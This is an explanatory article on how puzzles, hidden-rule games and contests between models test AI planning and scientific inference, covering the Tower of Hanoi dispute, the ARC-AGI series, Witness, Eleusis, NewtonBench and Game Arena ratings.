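- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
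- In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a single row by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking problem above.

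On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. For the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, even putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

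Critics of language models welcomed the study. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that nobody should want a general AI that makes mistakes in basic arithmetic, even though people sometimes do.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Its most damaging objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not finding a solution.

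Lawsen also objected to what the models were asked to produce. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and some models stopped early, saying they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. The Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest moves, which is an NP-hard problem, but the verifier accepted any valid plan, so a model that followed the instructions would have attempted a harder problem than the verifier required.

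In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited the river crossings to fewer than six pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to 12 discs. They kept their main conclusion because the models made mistakes long before running out of space. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Models also failed on river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

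A model can fail a puzzle because it doesn't find a method, or because it has one but makes a mistake while writing out a long answer. Asking for the full list of moves tests for both problems. The program that Lawsen asked for tests only whether the model can find a method, and not very strictly, since the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise.

As with the long spiral lists in Reasoning Gym, slips alone can look like a sudden collapse. Suppose that a model has the right method and gets each move right 99% of the time, independently:

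| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The chance of an error-free answer drops quickly because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. The first error would come at about move 100 on average, however long the full answer is, so an early error doesn't show that the model lacked a method. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten discs and failed before move 50 with twelve.

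Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, removed the need to find a method. They gave models a simple rule for which disc to move at each step, and labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text add up until one tips it into a wrong token, which gives an accuracy of

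$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ is a noise rate, $q$ is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function. When $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. These scores look like a plateau followed by a collapse, even though the model uses the same method at every length.

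The formula fitted most results from three models on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. Because it has two adjustable numbers, it could fit the results even if the explanation behind it is wrong, but the experiment still shows that models failed even when they had the method.

If slips are the problem, catching them should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate model call for each move, showing the model only what it needed for that step. They sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by $k$ votes, and discarded responses with warning signs such as bad formatting. If the right answer has probability $p$ and there is a single rival, the vote picks the right one with probability

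$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right ($p = 0.99$) and a move is accepted once it leads by four votes, the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle is about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues completed a run of over a million steps without an error, using fairly small models that weren't trained for reasoning. This result is for the whole system, including the voting, and it depends on someone having already divided the task into steps.

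Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that models playing Checkers Jumping made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few positions o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Different models mostly struggled with different positions. Voting on isolated moves failed beyond 11 checkers a side. When o4-mini also wrote out the next several moves before choosing one, it could solve puzzles with 13 a side, because a bad move often led to a visible contradiction later.

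In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the disputed tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out answer length as the obstacle, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. On river crossings that have a solution, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The solutions to these puzzles are short, so the difficulty is probably in finding the plan.

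So Lawsen was right that some of the river crossings were impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues were right that a lack of space didn't cause the collapse. On the Tower of Hanoi, the later experiments suggest that models made errors in carrying out the moves. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift carrying passengers between floors, so the collapse was not a permanent limit on long answers.

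### A small model that solves only hard puzzles

A model can also carry out long plans almost perfectly without learning what a person would call the point of the puzzle. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on only the fifteen puzzle. Its vocabulary had 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop to mark the end. Each training example listed the 16 squares of a scrambled board, followed by the tiles to slide. A conventional algorithm produced the examples by solving a million random boards.

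The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new sliding-tile boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the teacher's moves. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are more than ten trillion solvable boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

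The cause was the choice of training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million examples would probably include none that start that close. Every example passes through nearly solved boards at the end, but only after a long run of moves. The model had learned to continue the teacher's solutions from well-scrambled boards rather than to compare a board with the goal.

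Large models train on far more varied material, so this experiment doesn't show that they have the same gap. However, the way a test's boards are generated can hide such a gap. Bhatia's model would have scored nearly perfectly on random boards, while a test with equal numbers of boards at each distance from the solution would have exposed the failure.

### From moving blocks to planning a trip

Some of the competition domains look practical, with lorries delivering packages or rovers collecting samples on another planet. On the rover problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 and LAMA, the oldest of the three planners, solved 34. Even these problems are well defined, because the prompt lists every fact and permitted action, and a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't.

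Suppose instead that two colleagues want to visit three cities in five days. One wants the cheapest flights, the other wants to be home by Thursday, and nobody has said whether the client in the second city is free on Tuesday. There may be no plan that satisfies everyone, so someone has to decide how much a day at home is worth before a program can score the result. A good planner would also ask about Tuesday before booking anything. Corrêa and colleagues left out problems that involve durations or numerical quantities, which excludes most timetables and budgets.

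Models score lower on tests closer to this kind of work. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.0% with one step, 81.3% with two and 63.7% with three. GPT-4o fell from 59.0% with two steps to 40.0% with three. Both are older models, but these are steep falls for such short plans, given that GPT-5 could write more than a thousand correct steps for a lift.

A good score on a written puzzle may also fail to carry over to practical planning because practical plans usually unfold one step at a time. The Qwen model that Shen and colleagues trained on simulated business problems at first did far worse when it had to act step by step than when it could write out a whole answer. The training modestly improved its travel planning. In practical planning, some of the numbers are usually missing too, and if the environment's rules are hidden, the planner must also discover what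 its actions do.

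## Can puzzles and games test scientific inference?

A Blocksworld prompt lists every action and its effects, but in scientific inference the solver has to discover the rules by observing, guessing, choosing tests and revising. Science exams such as GPQA-Diamond require little of this and mainly test knowledge and calculation.

Games with hidden rules can test the missing steps. On one such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. On another, Witness, the best model tested in September solved 24% of the levels. Neither benchmark includes noisy measurements or expensive experiments.

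### Three numbers and a hidden rule

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a simple version of the problem in 1960. An experimenter has a secret rule about sets of three numbers and reveals that 2, 4, 6 fits it. The player proposes other sets and hears whether each one fits. Here are four rules that 2, 4, 6 satisfies, and what each predicts for four possible tests:

| Test | Even numbers, each two more than the last | Any numbers, each two more than the last | Any increasing numbers | Any even numbers |
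|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, 5, 7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 2, 10 | no | no | yes | no |
| 6, 4, 2 | no | no | no | yes |

Testing 8, 10, 12 wastes a turn because all four rules predict the same answer. Testing 3, 5, 7 eliminates two rules whatever the answer. If the answer is yes, testing 1, 2, 10 separates the remaining two rules, and if it is no, testing 6, 4, 2 does.

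A player who suspects the first rule and tries only sets like 8, 10, 12 may never discover that it is wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark built on games of this kind, explains that if the guess is narrower than the true rule, every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, so the answer is always yes. The player can discover the mistake only by trying something the guess forbids. In this benchmark, the hidden rule is a category, and the first examples come from a narrower category inside it. If the rule were "animals" and the examples were all dogs, a model that proposed only breeds of dog would never find out that cats fit too.

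Two tests are enough only if the true rule is one of the four. "Any three positive numbers" also fits 2, 4, 6 and predicts a yes for every test in the table. A real player isn't given a list of candidate rules, so part of the skill is thinking of them.

### Inferring a rule from given examples

In some benchmarks, the designer has already chosen the examples, so the solver is tested only on guessing the rule. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has the same format but often requires several rules at once. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, people take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

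Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-1 reached 53.5% in 2024, and the best on ARC-AGI-2 reached 24% in 2025. GPT-6.2 now scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. High scores have also become cheap. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at two cents a task.

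The test tasks are private, but a model can still be trained on millions of generated tasks like them. ARC Prize believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had learned ARC's format, but not how much that raised its score.

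In *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), the model reads descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and writes a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". A verifier checks the rule by running it as a program on every train in the prompt. GPT-5 solved 100% of the basic tasks, 90% of the easy ones, 72% of the medium ones and 46% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 93% of the basic tasks and 0% of the hard ones.

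Helff and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate correct rules. Its score rose from the equivalent of 3.8 levels out of 20 to 8.7. On similar tasks about houses, its score rose from 10.3% to 42.3%. The share of its rules that were valid programs also rose, from 80% to 100%, so some of the gain came from better formatting. On outside tests, the gains ranged from 17 points on school statistics to less than one on a set of logic questions.

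SLR's verifier accepts any rule that sorts the given trains correctly, even if a different rule generated them. The same problem arises with 2, 4, 6. Testing the rule on new cases is a stricter check. In Odeen, a game in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), players win by correctly labelling many unseen sequences of shapes, so the wording of their rule doesn't matter.

### Exploring a game without instructions

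ARC-AGI-3 also requires the model to choose its own tests. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Its only instructions are that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to find out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

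The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If people needed $h$ actions and the model needed $a$, the model's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unsolved level scores zero. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5. A model that matched people on the first two levels, took twice as many actions on the third and got stuck on the fourth would score $(1 + 2 + 3 \times 0.25)/15$, or 25%. Thinking for longer does not lower the score, because only actions in the game count.

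Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them solved every level. Its statement that humans score 100% therefore doesn't mean that everyone solves every game.

When the benchmark appeared, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.5%. Solving the first level at human speed in one game out of 13 would give the same score. These are selected results from ARC Prize's *Results* as of late November:

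| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
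| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two benchmarks, but not on the third, where Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Being good at inferring a rule from given examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model is good at exploring.

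Some of the differences may come from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and its best score was 99.9%. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% there.

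OpenAI had raised this issue in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the model together with its set-up. ARC Prize wanted identical conditions for every company, and it now reports results for both harnesses. The results table doesn't name the harness for each score, so small differences between rows mean little.

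In the second harness, GPT-6 Astra also beat the human baseline, using fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

Researchers disagree about what held earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the problem was perception rather than planning, since the model has to recognise objects in a grid of numbers. ARC Prize disagrees because a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, although the model still received the same kind of grid. But such a harness may handle some of the perception, and the model still scored 0% on another game with the same harness. To settle the question, researchers would have to change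 one thing at a time.

### Witness

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to test scientific inference. Its games are based on the video game *The Witness*, in which the player draws a path across a grid. Each game has a hidden rule about which paths are valid. The model draws a path by moving in four directions, then submits it. If the path breaks the rule, the model sees which cells were at fault. A text version of the board and a legend remove most of the difficulty of reading the image. The model can also record its guesses about the rule and carry them from level to level.

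The levels work like well-chosen tests in the number game. For each rule, the researchers' program lists wrong rules that a player might guess, and it picks levels so that each wrong rule conflicts with at least one solution. It also discards levels that random play or simple strategies can solve. This and other checks eliminated 97% of the candidate levels.

The main test has 17 private games of 20 levels each. Eighteen models played every game five times, without running code. The efficiency score uses the ARC-AGI-3 formula on the first five levels, which mostly teach the rules. The human baseline comes from successful plays by members of the research team who didn't know the rules, a narrower group than the members of the public ARC Prize used for its baseline.

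| Model | Levels solved (of 1,700) | Efficiency score, first 5 levels | Efficiency score, all 20 levels | Games completed (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 414 (24%) | 36.4 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 405 (24%) | 30.6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 399 (23%) | 29.8 | 12.8 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 389 (23%) | 27.6 | 11.3 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 249 (15%) | 24.6 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 262 (15%) | 23.0 | 3.4 | 0 |
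| Qwen3.8-27B | 112 (7%) | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The 24% figure understates how well Claude Fable 5 did on the levels it reached. A game ends at the first level the model can't solve within its limits, and all later levels count as unsolved. Fable 5 completed two of its 85 games and failed one level in each of the other 83, so it solved 414 of the 497 levels it attempted, or 83%. Most of those were early levels, though, and it usually got stuck after about five levels.

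Ning and colleagues then changed the conditions to find out what was limiting the models' scores. Replacing the text board with the raw grid cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 22.8 to 11.0 and Kimi K3's from 24.6 to 8.7, but hardly affected Claude Opus 5's. So perception can limit some models much more than others.

They also tried telling models the rules in an experiment on eight public games. Models had less room to reason, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. As a control, some runs got general advice of the same length instead of the rules.

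| Model | No help | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

The two leading models solved every level once they had the rules, so their main difficulty was discovering them. Qwen3.8-27B failed most of the games even with the rules, which means it also had trouble finding a path that obeyed a known rule. A low score on a hidden-rule game can therefore reflect weak planning as well as weak inference.

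Tools change the result as much as they do for Sudoku. With a harness that let it run code, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.1 instead of 30.6. Some of the gain came from trying many paths and using the game to find a valid one. The score was 55.3 when the researchers excluded levels solved that way, and 4.4 when they counted only levels where the model had produced the winning moves without code.

### What training on Witness changed

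Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 other games. The model played every game eight times in each of 30 rounds. It earned 1 point for each level solved and 0.5 for completing a ten-level game, and lost 0.005 for each response. No private test game shared a rule with the training games.

Training raised the model's efficiency score on the private games from 2.1 to 5.4 and the number of levels it solved from 67 to 122 (from 0.8 to 1.4 per game), measured with extended thinking turned off. With thinking on, the untrained model scored 6.4 and solved 112 levels, so training helped about as much as letting the model think longer. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't improve under the same training.

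Training seems to have improved the model's ability to apply a rule far more than its ability to find one. After ten rounds, its score on the eight public games rose from 8.0 to 15.9 without help, and from 10.1 to 47.7 when it was given the true rules. The researchers also used these games to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

They also tested the model on four outside benchmarks, this time with thinking on:

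| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | decoding invented ciphers | 73.8% | 4.8 |
| PhysGym | finding physical laws by experiment | 44.7% | 3.4 |
| WILT | ruling out wrong hypotheses in five tests | 86.3% | 2.3 |
| Failing-to-Falsify | choosing tests that could disprove a guess, in the 2, 4, 6 game | 50.7% | 6.1 |

The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.2. The evidence is clearest for CipherBank and WILT. For PhysGym the interval starts at zero, and for Failing-to-Falsify, which had the largest gain, it includes zero. Ning and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with a model given the same amount of training on mathematics or on puzzles with known rules. The results therefore show modest transfer to related tasks, but they can't show that training with hidden rules caused it.

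### Choosing the questions

A doctor making a diagnosis has to decide what to ask. *Query Your Way Out* (Cheng, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests this skill in language models with a guessing game about 960 specialised concepts, such as a rare disease, from eight fields. The model asks up to 15 multiple-choice questions, and a second model answers them using the concept's Wikipedia article. Questions that each halve the possibilities could single out one concept from 32,768 in 15 turns, while a question about one specific concept may eliminate only that concept.

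GPT-5 scored highest, at 33.4%. Several open reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.2%, compared with 16.4% for DeepSeek V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 6.6%, compared with 12.6% for the instruct version. According to the researchers, the open reasoning models tended to settle on a few candidates early and then ask questions to confirm them, as in the number game. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar claim about inferring hidden rules from records of games. But GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so long reasoning isn't always harmful. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The scores also depend on medical knowledge, because a model can't identify a disease it has no knowledge of, however good its questions are.

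*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) includes some problems that leave out the question. The model receives invented documents, such as receipts and letters about a shipment, and has to work out what problem they pose, solve it and take the action they require. A program generates the underlying logic puzzle and proves that it has exactly one solution and that every clue is needed to reach it. The benchmark has 600 instances, some of which instead state the question or give it in formal notation.

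Eisner tested 25 models. Without a stated question, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 80% of instances, GPT-6 Sol on 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22%. Opus 5.5 recovered most of the individual facts, but success required every fact and the right action. Stating the question raised most models' success rates by 9 to 37 points, made no difference to Grok 4.6's, and lowered GPT-6 Sol's by 14 points.

Content filters distort some of these results. For example, they blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts, and a blocked attempt is not evidence of how well the model reasons. Eisner also did not test people on the puzzles. The task is easier than finding a research question, because the prompt tells the model that the documents contain something to figure out.

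### Knowing when to stop testing

Scientists have to decide when the evidence is good enough. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) studied this decision with Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. A secret rule, such as "only red cards" or "alternate odd and even ranks", determines which cards a player may add to a row. On each turn, the model plays a card, learns whether the rule allows it, states its best guess and its confidence, and decides whether to submit the guess. It loses one point for each turn it delays and two for each wrong guess it submits.

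If the model is right with probability $p$, submitting now instead of a turn later saves one point with probability $p$ and loses two with probability $1-p$. It should submit when

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Of the 15 models tested, all from early 2026 or before, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with an average of 17.3 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. The maximum is 30, but no model can reach it because finding the rule takes some turns. Most models were overconfident, and when they reported 80% confidence, their guesses were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was too cautious. It rarely guessed wrong, but after finding the right rule it waited an average of 4.6 turns before guessing. Two models that are equally good at finding rules can therefore get quite different scores.

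The Hugging Face benchmark sensibly marks guesses by their predictions. A language model turns the guess into code, and a program compares it with the true rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. Suppose the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. Only red cards can follow, so the guess "only red cards" makes the same predictions and counts as correct.

### Simulated laboratories

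Other benchmarks use physics instead of cards and grids. NewtonBench, by Zheng, Tam and colleagues, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), each task hides an altered version of a known law, so that the model can't just recall the law from a textbook. The model has to recover the equation from experiments it chooses.

Suppose gravity in one of these worlds weakens with an unknown power $n$ of distance. Doubling the distance then divides the force by $2^n$, so two perfect measurements are enough to find $n$. If the force falls to an eighth, for example, $n$ is 3. Measurement error changes which experiment is worth doing. With errors of 10%, doubling the distance couldn't separate $n = 2$ from $n = 2.1$, because the force would fall by a factor of 4 in one case and about 4.3 in the other. Increasing the distance tenfold would give factors of 100 and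 126, which are easier to tell apart if the instrument can still detect such a weak force.

Researchers often test without noise. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran every NewtonBench task that way. To score each submitted law, a language model judged whether the equation had the right form, and a program measured its errors on 5,000 new inputs. Both checks are useful because an equation can predict well over the range tested and still have the wrong form.

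Other simulated laboratories supply some of what NewtonBench lacks:

- In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), the model explores rooms in which one physical law differs from ours. One room has ordinary physics, as a control.
- *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) has tasks in chemistry and gene regulation and limits the number of experiments.
- *LLM-IDEA* (2026) keeps the law the same but changes what the model can observe, so that in one version no amount of data could identify the law. A good scientist would notice this and ask for a different kind of measurement.
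- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes imperfect measurements from published research. Models struggled to find laws that both fitted the data and made scientific sense, and they didn't consistently choose the best of the laws they had proposed.

### Do these scores predict research performance?

In most of these games, the designer knows the answer and every action takes the same time and resources. ARC Prize notes that its ARC-AGI-3 has fixed mechanics and goals and doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A chemist may have to choose between a quick test that reveals little and a more informative one that takes a month, without knowing whether any of the current hypotheses is right. A program can't easily score that choice because nobody knows the correct answer.

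In its launch announcement for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) said that the earlier versions predicted and tracked major advances, from reasoning models to coding agents. But scores on many benchmarks rose in the same period, so the timing is weak evidence that these puzzles measure something that research depends on.

Scores on hidden-rule games don't predict one another very well. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, about twice the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for Opus 5. On the first five levels of Witness, Opus 5 scored slightly higher, 30.6 to Astra's 27.6. If the ranking changes between two games this similar, neither is likely to predict laboratory performance precisely.

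*EurekaBench* (2026) comes closer to actual research. Agents run experiments on problems from real science, such as how ice shelves flow or how turbulence affects a fusion reactor, and propose a mechanism. The strongest agents matched or beat human scientists at predicting results, but fell well short at drawing scientific insights from the mechanisms they found. Most hidden-rule games reward only correct predictions or successful actions, so they would not reveal this weakness.

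A direct test would compare many models' rankings on these games with their rankings on research quality, as judged by experts who didn't know which model had done the work. Since stronger models tend to do better at everything, researchers would also have to check whether the games predicted research quality better than a mathematics exam does.

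## What do games against other players test and teach?

In a hidden-rule game, a player that works out the rule can rely on it from then on. An opponent's play is harder to rely on because the opponent can adapt to what the player does. Games between models therefore test abilities that puzzles don't, but a model's score and what it learns from training both depend on the other players.

### What an opponent adds

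Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, shows the difference. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Suppose the first player declines to bet, and the second player holds the jack. If the second player also declines, the players compare cards and the jack loses. If the second player bets one chip, the opponent must either match it or fold. A fold wins the two chips in the pot, and a match loses one more chip. If the opponent folds with probability $f$, the bluff gains on average

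$$2f - (1-f) = 3f - 1$$

chips more than not betting. So the bluff is right if the opponent folds more than a third of the time, and wrong otherwise. The card alone doesn't determine the best move, and an opponent that notices frequent bluffs will fold less often.

Kuhn poker also hides information, since neither player sees the other's card. Chess players see the whole board but still have to anticipate each other's replies. In both games, a designer can make the problem harder by supplying a stronger opponent.

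The rules determine who won, so the verifier needs no answer key. But the result doesn't show whether each move was good. A chess player can leave the queen undefended and still win because the opponent misses it, and a good poker bet can lose because of an unlucky card.

### How results become ratings

Contests usually convert results into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

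$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, which could mean 76 wins in 100 games, or 60 wins and 32 draws. To rate a pool of models, a program works backwards and looks for the ratings that best fit all the results. If A scores 15 out of 20 against B, for example, that result alone suggests a lead of about 191 points.

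Ratings based on few games are imprecise. Two equally good models that play 40 games without draws could finish 26–14 by chance, which would suggest a rating gap of more than 100 points.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on the pool of players. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so their ratings are equal. If a second scissors player joins, rock's rating rises and paper's falls, although neither has changed its play. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case among language models. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 310.6 to 283.6 as the pool grew from 23 models to 39, although the model and its set-up stayed the same. Ratings also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 45.6 to 146.9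 over the same period, after the researchers updated its harness.

Contest organisers also have to decide what to do about illegal or unreadable moves. In *ChessArena* (2025), a program couldn't read 51.1% of o3's responses in one mode of play, while 1.6% were readable but illegal. Listing the legal moves in the prompt raised Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking's share of legal responses from 74.4% to 97.6%. If a contest counts every bad response as a loss, its ratings partly measure how well models follow the format. If it lists the legal moves or allows another try, the ratings depend more on choosing good moves and less on knowing the rules and keeping track of the board.

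### Public contests

The largest current contest is Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. It began in 2025 with a knockout chess exhibition, which OpenAI's o3 won, according to Chessdom. Models received the game as text and had no tools and no check on their moves. Because one lucky match can decide a place in a knockout, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a plan to base the official ranking on matches between every pair of models.

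In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. By November, Gemini 3 Flash ranked twelfth of 39 at chess.

This turnover supports the argument in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) that contests between models avoid saturation because the opponents keep improving. That argument won't hold for every game, though. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so once several models play it perfectly, their results can't separate them.

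The November results from Plomecka and colleagues cover 147,015 matches in ten games. These are some of the ratings:

| Model | Overall | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Bargaining | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1648 | 0 | 317 | not rated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1372 | 613 | 244 | not rated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1315 | 907 | 252 | not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1437 | 716 | 246 | 439 |
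| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1245 | 488 | 274 | 412 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 693 | 579 | 152 | 375 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 1134 | 436 | 218 | 417 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 0 | 58 | 161 | 313 |

The weakest model in each game is rated zero, so a 600 in chess and a 600 in Dots and Boxes don't represent equal skill. But the spread of ratings within each game shows that chess separates the models much more sharply than bargaining does. In bargaining, the gap between the best and worst models implies an expected score of about 0.86 for the best, while in chess the best model should almost always beat the worst.

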